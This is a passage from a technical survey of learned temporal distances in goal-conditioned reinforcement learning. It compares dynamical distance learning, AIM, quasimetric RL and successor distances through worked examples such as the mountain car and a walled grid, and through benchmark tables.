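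*ChronoSRL* (2026) relies less on the learned distance. It uses step counts to shape how its critic represents states, then estimates value from separate predictions of when the agent will reach the goal and how much time it will spend there.

### Short episodes and clumsy policies

A step count also depends on how well the current policy moves. An agent that picks its direction at random in the two corridors takes 60 steps on average to first get from (0,0) to (5,0), although the route has only 5. In episodes of 50 steps, no recorded trip can be longer than 50, so the learned count is lower than that policy's true average. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards zero, but say that it shrinks for short distances and that they did not find it a major limitation in practice.

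The regression counts steps to every later visit to a state, not just the first. If an agent stands at (0,0) for a whole 50-step episode, the pairs drawn from that rollout are 12.5 steps apart on average, so the network learns that (0,0) is 12.5 steps from itself. The paper's theory avoids this by ending the episode at the goal and setting the distance there to zero.

A clumsy policy produces inflated distances, but in a deterministic world this may not matter for long. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that a policy trained to the optimum on the previous policy's distances never takes longer than the previous policy from any state. If the two take equally long from every state, both are already as fast as possible.

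The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the new policy takes longer than the old one from some state, and consider the closest such state to the goal. The new route can have the lower total only if at some step it is nearer to the goal than the old route was at that step. From that nearer state, the new policy is at least as fast as the old one, so the whole trip is shorter, which contradicts the assumption.

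The theorem assumes that the policy's distance to the goal is finite from every state, which isn't true of a policy that idles at (0,0). It therefore shows that an agent with a slow route round the wall will learn a fast one, but not that an agent with no route will find one.

Because the counts are conditional on arrival, they can also contradict each other. Akella describes a process in which no action has any effect. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability $p$, and state 2 leads to state 6 with probability $p$ or else to a trap. Otherwise the process goes from state 1 to state 6 by a longer path, in three steps. The distance from 1 to 2 is 1, and so is the distance from 2 to 6. With $p=0.5$, the distance from 1 to 6 is

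$$\frac{2p^2+3(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)}=\frac{2}{0.75}\approx 2.67$$

The trip via state 2 appears to take 2 steps, less than the direct distance. That breaks the triangle inequality, which optimal distances always satisfy and some later methods build into the network.

### No data from the far side of the wall

For local optima, the most important weakness of a learned distance is that it is reliable only between states the agent has visited. An agent at a local optimum has visited very few.

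An agent that idles near (0,0) collects pairs of states from the left end of the lower corridor. Its data contain no trip to (0,2), and even random movement almost never produces one, so the network has to extrapolate the distance from (0,0) to (0,2). In the data, squares with slightly different coordinates are a few steps apart, so a network whose output varies smoothly with its inputs may well predict a small distance. The learned reward then has the same fault as the straight-line distance it was meant to replace, and the agent collects no new data that would correct it.

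Hartikainen and colleagues showed that the method can learn the shape of a maze. In an S-shaped maze, the predicted distances followed the walls closely. But each episode began at a random point in the maze, so the network received data from every part of the route. An agent that always starts in the same place has to reach those parts itself to collect the data.

*Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which learned step distances at about the same time, has the same limitation. It trained its distance estimate on the policy's own rollouts or on random trajectories that began where those rollouts ended. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* that this estimate is useful only once the agent has visited the goal.

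A learned model of the environment can supply more data. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes LEXA, a 2021 agent that takes its step counts from rollouts imagined by such a model. Large robot models now also use the predicted time remaining as a reward. Imagined rollouts are easy to generate, but there is little reason to trust a model's predictions about the upper corridor if it has never received data from there.

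Hartikainen and colleagues approached coverage through the choice of goals. They never ask for the distance to an unvisited state. When no person is choosing, the rule is

$$g=\arg\max_{s\in\text{recent states}} d(s_0,s)$$

so the agent heads for the visited state that seems farthest from the start. For the last tenth of each episode it acts at random. It therefore spends its random steps at the edge of the known region, not near the start, where they would be wasted.

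This works well in the two corridors. Suppose the farthest square the agent has reached is (4,0). It walks there and spends the last 5 steps of a 50-step episode moving at random, which takes it at least one square farther about 55% of the time. The new square becomes the goal. If the agent could always return to the farthest square it had reached, a few dozen such episodes would bring it to (0,2), the farthest square of all. The rule ignores the wall and sends the agent away from the start, which is the right direction here.

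The layout is convenient, though. If it also had a dead end 30 steps from the start, the rule would keep sending the agent there once the agent had found its far end, because that square would stay the farthest. This would happen whether or not the agent had found a goal 22 steps away in another branch. The number of steps can also be large just because movement is slow. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) gives a toy example with one fast branch and one sticky branch that slows movement. An agent rewarded for reaching states many steps from those it has already visited chooses the sticky branch.

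In simulation, robots trained with the rule learned to run and balance a pole without any task reward. They travelled farther than robots trained with a method that rewards many distinguishable skills. Hartikainen and colleagues concede that this measure suits their method, which is designed for distance, while the other is designed for variety.

### A height function in place of a step count

Durugkar and colleagues obtain a reward based on steps without regressing on step counts. They start with the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The first distribution, $\rho_\pi$, is the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state, and the second puts all its probability on the goal.

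To measure how far, they use a time-step metric $d_T^\pi(s,g)$, the expected number of steps until policy $\pi$ first reaches $g$ from $s$. Since everything has to go to one place, the work is a weighted average:

$$W(\pi)=\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,d_T^{\pi}(s,g)$$

Apart from a constant factor of $1-\gamma$, this is the same kind of sum that dynamical distance learning uses to penalize the agent. The important difference is that an attempt that never reaches the goal now counts as infinitely long.

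Estimating all these distances directly would be as hard as evaluating the policy. The Wasserstein distance has a second, equivalent form, called the dual:

$$W(\pi)=\max_f\ \Big[f(g)-\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\,f(s)\Big]$$

Here $f$ assigns a height to every state, and the maximum is over functions that can't change too quickly. Durugkar and colleagues require that $f$ change by at most 1, on average, with each step the agent takes. The best such function puts the goal as high as possible above the states where the agent spends its time.

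If the agent in the two corridors already walks the route, $f$ can rise by 1 at each of the 22 steps. At any point on the route, $f$ is then lower than at the goal by the remaining route distance, which is 22 at the start. The method recovers this distance from single steps, without measuring the length of any trip.

In practice a network learns $f$ from recent transitions while the policy learns from the reward

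$$r=f(s',g)-b$$

where $b$ is the greatest height. One network tries to widen the gap between the agent and the goal, and the policy tries to close it, hence the name Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation, or AIM.

Subtracting $b$ keeps the reward from being positive, which can matter if episodes end when the agent reaches the goal. Durugkar and colleagues also tried an existing imitation method whose reward was positive near the goal, and it failed to learn. When they shifted the reward to be always negative, the method performed about as well as AIM. They suspect that the agent had been stopping just short of the goal to keep collecting reward, which the $e^{-d}$ reward also encourages in *Point Maze*.

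### When the shortest average trip is the best policy

Durugkar and colleagues prove that with deterministic dynamics, the policy that minimizes $W$ is also the best policy for the sparse reward. If a trip takes exactly $T$ steps, its sparse return is $\gamma^T$, and

$$W=T-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(1-\gamma^T\big)$$

The first falls as $T$ grows and the second rises, so both favour the shortest trip.

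When $T$ is random, the two can disagree. With $\gamma=0.99$, return to the route that takes 2 steps half the time and 20 otherwise:

| Route | Average steps | Sparse return (higher is better) | $W$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 20 steps, equally likely | 11 | 0.899 | 1.00 |
| Always 11 steps | 11 | 0.895 | 0.64 |

The sparse reward slightly favours the gamble, because discounting makes the gain from arriving early larger than the loss from arriving late. The Wasserstein distance clearly favours the steady route, which changes the task, though a designer may want that change.

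### AIM in a walled room and on the robot arm

The first experiment resembles the two corridors. On a 10 by 10 grid, the goal lies inside a room, and the agent has to go round the room to find the door. The agent learned to reach the goal within 100 updates with AIM, but not with the sparse reward or the negative straight-line distance.

Another baseline learned its distance by regressing on step counts, much as Hartikainen and colleagues did. It never reached the goal, even with up to five times as much experience. The coverage problem would explain this. The experiment used a single fixed goal, so the baseline apparently had none of the intermediate goals that moved Hartikainen and colleagues' agents outward.

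AIM succeeded even though its data had the same gaps. Durugkar and colleagues credit the term that raises $f$ at the goal, which pushes exploration in the direction where $f$ climbs most steeply. The other term probably helps too. It lowers $f$ most where the agent spends most of its time, so a spot where the agent idles becomes less attractive than its surroundings, much like an anti-goal. This account is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee success, because nothing in the training objective limits $f$ at a goal that no recorded step connects to the other states. The network could still raise $f$ on the squares just across the wall from the goal.

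With AIM, the agent also found its way when wind made movement random in six of the ten columns. Upward moves there succeeded only 60% of the time, and sideways moves drifted down 40% of the time. In another variant, walking off one edge brought the agent back at the opposite edge, and the learned reward changed smoothly across the jump. A version that limited how quickly $f$ changed with the coordinates, rather than with the agent's steps, did not capture these connections.

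Durugkar and colleagues then ran experiments on the simulated arm tasks that Plappert and colleagues used, with hindsight relabelling throughout. They used six runs to estimate each method's odds of reaching the goal after 2,000 interactions for reaching with an empty gripper and a million for the other tasks. The table converts their results to ratios of odds. A ratio of 2 means the odds of success were twice as high, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

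| Task | AIM against sparse reward | AIM against distance reward | AIM plus sparse reward, against distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 1.8* | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Push | 129* | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Pick and place | 27* | 0.22* | 0.90 |
| Reach | 24* | 0.007* | 0.03* |

AIM clearly beat the sparse reward. Durugkar and colleagues also write that AIM, with or without the sparse reward, had odds similar to the distance reward's on three of the four tasks. Their results support this only for AIM combined with the sparse reward. AIM alone was significantly worse than the distance reward on two tasks. On pushing, the difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the two are equal because AIM's estimated odds were nine times lower.

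The distance reward did far better than the sparse one here on every task except sliding, although Plappert and colleagues had found that sparse rewards did better than distance rewards when both were used with relabelling. They used a different learning algorithm and trained for longer, so the distance reward may only give a faster start.

Straight-line distance is a fair guide to these arm tasks, so the results on them show that AIM can come close to a good hand-written reward. The walled room is the only test of whether AIM can replace a bad one. On the arm, adding the regressed step counts to the sparse reward helped with picking up objects, but slowed pushing and made sliding fail.

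### Far-off goals, but uncertain ones too

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, combined AIM's height function with practice on far-off goals. They state that the learned distance is reliable only within the explored region, so their agent looks up heights only for states it has visited and uses them to choose its next practice goals.

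The agent chooses practice goals using both distance and a classifier trained to separate visited states from examples of the desired outcome. The classifier gives a probability near one half for anything unlike either group. The agent prefers goals that are many steps from the start and for which the classifier's output is uncertain, and it moves on to the desired outcome as the classifier begins to recognize it.

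Cho and colleagues tested this in U-shaped, N-shaped and spiral mazes, with a four-legged robot and with an arm. Their method was the only one whose practice goals moved steadily towards the desired outcome in all the tasks. Rival methods that relied on straight-line distance had trouble with the walls.

They then removed the classifier and chose goals by learned distance alone, which is close to Hartikainen and colleagues' rule. The agent struggled to make progress in most environments. The height function developed a false peak inside the explored region before the agent had found anything farther away, so the practice goals gathered at that peak. The agent kept returning there, collected more of the same data and never corrected the error. Choosing goals by uncertainty alone moved them outward, but erratically, because the classifier sometimes misclassified familiar states as new.

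## The mountain car: learning the shortest one-way travel time

Straight-line distance can mislead an agent even where there are no walls. In the mountain-car task, a small car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak for the slope. Sutton notes in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the car must first move away from the goal. It has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed on the way down.

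The version in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, part of a widely used library of test environments, has simple equations. The car's position $x$ lies between −1.2 and 0.6, with the valley floor at about −0.52 and the flag at 0.5. At each step, the agent chooses a push $a$ of −1 (left), 0 or 1 (right), and the velocity $v$ and position change as follows:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+0.001\,a_t-0.0025\cos(3x_t)\qquad\quad x_{t+1}=x_t+v_{t+1}$$

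On the steepest part of the slope, gravity is 2.5 times as strong as the engine. A car that starts at rest on the valley floor and pushes right stalls at $x=-0.24$ after 38 steps, little more than a quarter of the way to the flag. It can reach the flag by always pushing in the direction of travel. It then swings right to $-0.24$, left to the barrier at $-1.2$, and right again past the flag, which takes 119 steps in all. A car that starts at rest at the flag and pushes left passes the valley floor after only 33 steps.

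Suppose the agent receives a penalty equal to its horizontal distance from the flag at every step of a 200-step episode. If it pushes right throughout, the car rocks between positions −0.52 and −0.24, and the penalties total about 175. The 119-step climb has a total penalty of about 122, so climbing still gives the higher return. However, backing up the left slope increases the penalty at once, and the agent makes up for this only if it goes on to complete the climb. An agent that rocks on the right slope has therefore missed a better policy under the same reward.

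Position also leaves out velocity, the other half of the car's state. On the final swing, the car crosses the valley floor at a speed of about 0.06 and is then 19 steps from the flag. A car at rest in the same place is just as close in position, but it still has to do all the backing up needed to gain speed.

Sutton avoided the trap with a penalty of 1 per step and no distance term. In the run he plots, the agent never acted at random. Its value estimates all started at zero, which was optimistic, so it kept trying new places until it found the goal. Its final estimates approximate the number of steps remaining from each combination of position and velocity, but only for that one goal.

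### Why the best travel times form a quasimetric

An agent with many possible goals needs a travel time for every pair of states. If it always takes the fastest route, these times have a useful structure. Let $d^*(s,g)$ be the lowest total cost of getting from $s$ to $g$. It is never negative, it is zero when the agent is already there, and it obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d^*(s,g)\ \le\ d^*(s,m)+d^*(m,g)$$

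The shortest travel time from $s$ to $g$ can't be longer than the shortest time from $s$ to an intermediate state $m$ plus the shortest time from $m$ to $g$, because going through $m$ is one way of getting to $g$. A function with these properties is a quasimetric. An ordinary distance must also be the same in both directions, which the mountain car's travel times aren't.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, also prove the converse: every quasimetric gives the shortest travel times for some task. In that task, the agent can jump directly from any state to any other, and each jump takes a time equal to the quasimetric distance. The triangle inequality guarantees that no series of jumps is faster than a direct one. So a network that can represent every quasimetric and nothing else can represent the right answer to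 any such task, while ruling out many wrong ones. With a single goal, there is no comparable structure to exploit, because the shortest travel times to one goal can follow any pattern.

The travel times of an arbitrary goal-conditioned policy need not form a quasimetric, because the policy can behave differently for each goal. Suppose an agent can move from state A to state B and from B to state C. Its policy makes the first move when the goal is B, and makes the second when it is at B and the goal is C. But when it is at A and the goal is C, it stays where it is. The travel time is then 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and infinite from A to C, which violates the triangle inequality. Wang and colleagues use a three-state example of this kind. A fixed policy that ignored the goal couldn't produce this violation, because its average time from A to C could never exceed its average time from A to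 B plus its average time from B to C.

The objective here counts only the time until the agent first arrives, so the mountain car may cross the flag at full speed. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers agents that keep collecting reward after they arrive. These agents do best by staying at the goal, or by returning as quickly as possible if they can't stay. The optimal values still satisfy the triangle inequality, and according to *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (2024), they also do so with potential-based shaping.

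### Pulling the states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), applies an idea similar to Durugkar and colleagues' height function to all pairs of states at once. It looks for the quasimetric $d$ that solves

$$\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d(s,g)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s')\le c(s,s')\ \text{ for every transition from } s \text{ to } s'$$

where $c(s,s')$ is the cost of the transition, usually 1. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains. The links don't stretch, so the objects stop moving apart when the shortest chain is taut, and the gap between them then equals its length.

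Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw recorded transitions, and penalize the network wherever it gives a distance greater than the transition's cost.
2. Draw starts and goals at random from the data, and push each pair apart.
3. Raise the weight of the penalty if the violations exceed a set tolerance, and lower it if they don't.
4. Train a model that predicts the result of each action, and train the policy to choose actions whose predicted result is close to the goal.

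The network's final layer compares two states with a formula that always gives a quasimetric, so training never has to enforce the triangle inequality. Unlike temporal-difference learning, the method doesn't build its estimates on other estimates.

A graph with four states illustrates this. Let V be a car at rest on the valley floor, R a car stalled on the right slope, L a car high on the left slope and T a car at the hilltop. Moving between V and R, or between V and L, takes one unit of time in either direction. Moving from L through the valley to T takes two units, and rolling from T down to R takes one. These last two moves are one-way.

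To find the distance from R to T, add up the limits along the only route:

$$d(R,T)\ \le\ d(R,V)+d(V,L)+d(L,T)\ \le\ 1+1+2=4$$

Pushing R and T apart raises the distance until it stops at 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. The table compares the results with those of the same method when the distance has to be symmetric, and with the average travel time of a car that picks its moves at random.

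| Distance to T from | QRL | Symmetric distance | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, right slope | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| V, valley floor | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| L, left slope | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With the QRL distances, a car at V that always moves to the next state nearest T goes to L and then to T. With the symmetric distance, the easy roll from T to R also makes R look close to T. The car moves from V to R, can only go back to V, and rocks between the two forever. The random-move distances, which are the behaviour distances for data from a random policy, happen to put the states in the right order here, but they make the trip from V look three times as long as the shortest one.

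If the data contained no transition from L to T, the network would keep raising the distances to the hilltop without limit. Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the push as distances grow. In their mountain-car experiments, the push falls to half strength at a distance of 500 and nearly vanishes by 1,000.

### What the recovery theorem needs

Wang and colleagues prove that the solution equals the optimal distance for almost every start and goal drawn during training. The proof follows the chain argument. The optimal distances satisfy all the limits, and no quasimetric that satisfies them can exceed the optimal distance between any two states. The average distance therefore reaches its maximum only when the quasimetric matches the optimal distances.

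This requires deterministic dynamics, because otherwise one lucky transition would count as a move the agent could always make. The limits must cover every possible transition, and the sampled starts and goals must include the pairs of interest. The optimization must also search over all quasimetrics, which no actual network does.

A second theorem relaxes that last condition. It assumes that the network can approximate any quasimetric and lets each distance exceed its limit by at most $\epsilon$. With a cost of 1 per transition, the learned distance is then never more than $(1+\epsilon)\,d^*$, and

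$$P\big[\,d<(1+\epsilon)\,d^*-\delta\,\big]\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}[d^*]$$

for any margin $\delta$. For small $\epsilon$ this is a strong result, since errors on single steps can't build up into large errors over long trips. But the experiments used $\epsilon=0.25$ and enforced the limits only on average. If trips take 50 steps on average, the bound with $\epsilon=0.25$ would allow half of all pairs to fall short by more than 25 steps. The theorem explains why the method should work, but it guarantees little about the networks in the experiments.

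Coverage is the harder condition to meet in practice. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) point out that QRL limits distances only along sampled transitions, so the network has to generalize how distances change along other feasible movements. Later variants of QRL, such as those in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), change the training objective but keep the quasimetric form.

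### Ten goals for the mountain car

To check the learned distances against the true ones, Wang and colleagues divided the mountain car's positions and velocities into a grid of 160 by 160 states. The training data consisted of about 200,000 transitions from 1,019 episodes of random pushes. They then ran each trained agent from all 25,600 states, giving it 200 steps per run to reach its goal.

One goal was the hilltop. The other nine were specific combinations of position and velocity, and for each of these the agent had to reach a surrounding 13-by-13 block of states. A perfect planner with full knowledge of the dynamics scores 100. The scores are averages over five training runs, except for those of the two planners in the last rows.

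| Method | Hilltop | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Planner limited to the recorded transitions | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| Planner with full knowledge | 100 | 100 |

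Contrastive RL learns which states tend to follow each action in the data, so it reflects the behaviour distance. The behaviour here was random pushing, which is a poor guide to the fastest route. Contrastive RL's score on the nine goals also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33.

The quasimetric form accounts for most of the improvement on the nine goals. It raised Q-learning from 22.1 to 85.5, level with QRL, so these scores give no reason to prefer QRL's objective to ordinary Q-learning with the same kind of network. Wang and colleagues instead argue for their objective because it learned the shape of the true distances much sooner and reproduced finer detail. When the hilltop was the only goal, plain Q-learning without relabelling scored slightly higher than QRL, at 98.7 to 97.7.

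The symmetric distance did just as well on the hilltop, which is surprising because the climb is the textbook case of a trip that takes longer one way than the other. This may be because of how the researchers built the data. Episodes ended when the car reached the top, and the hilltop goal was a separate state with transitions leading into it but none leading out. The data therefore contained no quick trip down from the goal to make the right slope look close. Removing the move from T to R in the four-state graph has the same effect, and the symmetric distances to T become 4, 3 and 2, which are correct. The nine other goals were ordinary states that the car could both enter and leave, and there the symmetric distance lost 12 points.

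QRL also beat the planner that used only the recorded transitions, by 27 points on the hilltop and 10 on the other goals. The network must have filled in some missing transitions correctly, presumably because similar states behave similarly in this task. The recovery theorem doesn't cover this kind of generalization, and a sharp boundary such as a wall could make it fail.

### Mazes and robot arms

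The maze2d benchmark provides recorded movements of a point-like robot in three mazes, from a small U-shaped one to a large one. The agent learns from these recordings alone. A score of 100 means it performs as well as a handwritten controller. Wang and colleagues tested both a fixed goal in each maze and random goals. They trained QRL's policy partly to imitate the recorded actions.

| Method | Fixed goal, average | Fixed goal, U-maze | Random goals, average | Random goals, U-maze |
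|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | 142.3 | 71.7 | 162.9 | 150.6 |
| Contrastive RL | 62.3 | 95.1 | 150.7 | 142.4 |
| MSG, 64 critics | 105.8 | 101.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Diffuser with a handwritten controller | 123.2 | 113.9 | 131.8 | 128.5 |

MSG is a cautious form of Q-learning for recorded data, and Diffuser generates whole trajectories, which the controller then follows. QRL had the highest average in both settings, but its lead over contrastive RL was small with random goals.

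In the U-maze with a fixed goal, QRL did worse than all three of these alternatives, even though it should handle exactly this shape. The U itself probably wasn't the problem, because QRL had the best score in the same maze with random goals. The fixed-goal results were also noisy, with standard deviations of 26 for QRL and MSG and 46 for contrastive RL. Wang and colleagues don't explain the low score.

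The researchers then trained agents from scratch on the simulated arm tasks that Plappert and colleagues introduced. When the agents observed exact positions, only QRL and contrastive RL learned anything on pushing and sliding. QRL passed contrastive RL's final success rate, reached after a million steps, with 4.9 times less experience on pushing and 2.7 times less on sliding. No method they tried made progress on sliding from camera images.

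These runs don't contradict Andrychowicz and colleagues' success with hindsight relabelling on pushing and sliding. Wang and colleagues withheld the reward function from every method, so their DDPG with relabelling counted a success only when the whole state matched the goal. The original version required only that the object be close enough to its target.

Adding a quasimetric network to relabelled DDPG didn't help on the arm, though the same change had made Q-learning work on the mountain car. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the intermediate values that DDPG has to learn during training. In the mountain car, the agent picks the best of three actions directly from its estimates. The arm's movements are continuous, so DDPG needs a separate policy network, and its critic has to estimate that policy's travel times while the policy is still poor. Those times may not form a quasimetric,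 in which case the critic can't represent them. QRL avoids this problem because it never estimates them.

### A distance to add up and a distance to follow

Hartikainen and colleagues used their learned distance as a reward, summed over the rollout. QRL uses its distance as a value, which already represents the total travel time remaining, so the policy only has to choose the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal.

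Both approaches are safe in a deterministic task if the distance is the exact number of steps to the goal. The next state on the shortest route is always one step closer, so an agent that follows the distance can't get stuck. *Navigation functions* calls this distance, the optimal cost-to-go, the optimal navigation function. An agent that minimizes the sum of the distances also does best on the shortest route. After $k$ steps, no policy can be closer than $d^*(s_0,g)-k$, and the shortest route achieves this at every step until it arrives, so it has the lowest total for any episode length and any discount factor.

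Errors affect the two uses differently. Suppose an agent is 12 steps from its goal, but the network estimates 9. At the next states along the route, its estimates are 10, 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0. Neighbouring estimates never differ by more than 1, so they satisfy all of QRL's limits. The error remains because the network hasn't finished pushing the states apart.

An agent that minimizes this distance stays where it is, because 9 is less than 10. Even a very shallow false minimum can trap it. Better exploration won't help, since the policy is already optimal for this distance. The agent will leave only if the distance is made more accurate.

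For an agent that minimizes the sum of the distances, standing still for five steps gives a total of 45 and setting out gives 44, and the gap widens after that. The best policy is therefore to leave whenever at least five steps remain. But for the first four steps, the running total is higher for setting out than for staying, so a learner that looks only a few steps ahead can still settle on staying. A larger error in the network's estimates can also change which policy is best. If the network estimates that a spot just across a wall from the goal is 2 steps away when the true distance is 22, standing there can again give a lower total than walking to the goal, as it did with the straight-line distance.

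This fits Hartikainen and colleagues' simulated valve, where summing the learned distance worked but following it greedily failed. QRL's results show that following a distance can work well when the estimates are good enough. In the mazes, Wang and colleagues also tried something closer to summing, using a planner that sampled action sequences in QRL's learned model and took the learned value as a reward at each of five steps. The planner averaged 50.7 with fixed goals and 60.7 with random ones, compared with 142.3 and 162.9 for the policy trained to follow the distance. The planner's short horizon and random sampling could account for much of that gap, so this is weak evidence about summing.

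A partly trained QRL network is also more likely to place a goal too near than too far, as straight-line distance does when a wall is in the way. QRL's limits keep distances from being too large along recorded routes, but only the training objective that pushes states apart keeps them from being too small. Wang and colleagues note that search algorithms such as A* can still find the best route with a distance that never overestimates. These algorithms keep other routes open, whereas an agent that follows the distance commits to one move at a time. The researchers suggest that an agent should deliberately test pairs of states that look close but have no short recorded path between them. Their own agents explored only by adding noise to the policy's actions.

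## Random dynamics and large mazes: learned distances since 2024

Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL) recovers the shortest travel times only when the outcome of every action is certain. If outcomes are random, "the number of steps to the goal" can be defined in several ways, and the best route may depend on the definition.

Suppose the wall between the two corridors has a hatch at (0,1) that lets the agent climb from its start at (0,0) to the goal at (0,2) in two steps. The hatch fails half the time. In one version it jams and the agent can try again, while in the other it drops the agent into a pit the agent can't leave. The table compares both versions with the safe walk of 22 steps.

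| Meaning of distance | Hatch that jams | Hatch above a pit | Walk round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible steps | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Average over successful trips | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Average over all trips | 3 | infinite | 22 |
| Successor distance with $\gamma=0.99$, in steps | 3.0 | 71 | 22 |

Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, learn the distance in the first row, which is the smallest number of steps in which the agent has any chance of reaching the goal. This distance obeys the triangle inequality and depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Every recorded trip gives an upper limit on it, because a trip that took 30 steps shows that 30 can be enough. But an agent that minimizes this distance climbs through the hatch even when there is a pit below, a weakness QRL shares.

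Hartikainen and colleagues used the average over successful trips as their dynamical distance. It doesn't account for the pit either, and it can break the triangle inequality. The average over all trips includes failures but is infinite wherever the agent might fail permanently, so it can't rank a route that works 99% of the time above one that works 1% of the time.

### Discounted chances in place of step counts

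The last row shows the successor distance, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define as

$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=\min_{\pi}\,\log\frac{p^{\pi}(g\mid g)}{p^{\pi}(g\mid s)}$$

Here $p^{\pi}(g\mid s)$ is the discounted share of time that an agent spends at $g$ if it starts at $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The agent has to arrive at $g$ before it can spend any time there. If it first arrives after $T$ steps, then $p^{\pi}(g\mid s)$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$ times $p^{\pi}(g\mid g)$, so the definition simplifies to

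$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=-\log\,\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

with $\gamma^T=0$ for a trip that never arrives. Failures lower the expectation but don't make the distance infinite unless every attempt fails.

In a deterministic world, the successor distance is the number of steps times $\log(1/\gamma)$, so dividing any successor distance by $\log(1/\gamma)$ converts it into steps. For the hatch above the pit, the expectation is $0.5\times0.99^2\approx0.490$, and the distance is 0.713, or 71 steps. The gamble is as good as a guaranteed trip of 71 steps, and walking round is better.

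A permanent failure on half of all attempts adds $\log 2/\log(1/\gamma)$ steps to the effective length of any route. This is 693 steps with $\gamma=0.999$, 69 with $\gamma=0.99$, and 6.6 with $\gamma=0.9$. In the last case, the hatch counts as 8.6 steps, so the agent risks the pit. The discount factor, even when chosen for other reasons, determines how many extra steps the agent will walk to avoid a given risk.

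The triangle inequality holds because passing through an intermediate state $w$ is one way of reaching $g$. The expected discount for that trip is the product of the discounts for its two legs, and the best policy for reaching $g$ does at least as well. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)\le d_{\text{SD}}(s,w)+d_{\text{SD}}(w,g)$$

The successor distance obeys this rule in Akella's process, where average step counts broke it. The average step count from state 1 to state 6 was 2.67, although the two legs through state 2 added up to only 2. With $\gamma=0.99$, the successor distance is about 31 steps for the whole trip and, because each leg fails half the time, about 70 for each leg.

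### Learning the successor distance from recordings

To estimate this distance, Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning. They draw a batch of recorded states and actions and pair each with a state that came later in the same trajectory. A critic then learns to pick the right partner for each from all the later states in the batch. With enough data, its score approaches

$$f(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{C\,p(g)}$$

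where $p(g)$ is how often $g$ turns up as a later state and $C$ is an unknown constant. The negative of this score looks like a distance, but it usually isn't zero between a state and itself. Subtracting $f(s,a,g)$ from the score for starting at $g$ removes both $p(g)$ and $C$ and leaves the successor distance.

Myers and colleagues do this in two ways. Their one-step method writes the critic as $c(g)-d(s,a,g)$, where the network for $d$ can only produce quasimetrics, and discards $c$ after training. Their two-step method trains an ordinary contrastive critic, then fits a quasimetric network to the differences between the critic's scores. In both cases, the policy learns to choose actions that leave a short distance to the goal.

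They first tested the two-step method on a flat navigation task with four types of one-way recordings, where reaching some goals required joining pieces of different recordings. Their agent reached about 80% of goals, and the best earlier method reached about 50%. They then tested it on recordings of the simulated ant in mazes of three sizes. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over two datasets per maze size.

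| Method | U-shaped | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor distance, one step | 90.3 | 80.5 | 71.3 |
| Successor distance, two steps | 93.8 | 72.1 | 61.4 |
| Contrastive RL | 78.7 | 72.1 | 51.4 |
| QRL | 78.5 | 75.0 | 52.2 |

Contrastive RL learns from the same kind of comparison but doesn't enforce the triangle inequality, so the gap between its scores and those in the first two rows roughly measures how much the inequality helps. The gain is largest in the large mazes, where joining short trips should matter most. The results are weaker evidence about randomness, because contrastive RL also handles random outcomes and scored about the same as QRL. All the networks were small.

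The estimated distance also differs from the defined one, because the definition uses the best policy for each goal, whereas contrastive learning measures how the agent moved in the recordings. Applying the triangle inequality can join recorded trips, but it can't remove every needless detour from them. Steccanella and colleagues object that the resulting distances depend on the policy that collected the data and have no intuitive meaning. Converting the distances to steps gives them an intuitive meaning, but they still depend on that policy.

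### From the recorded policy to the best one

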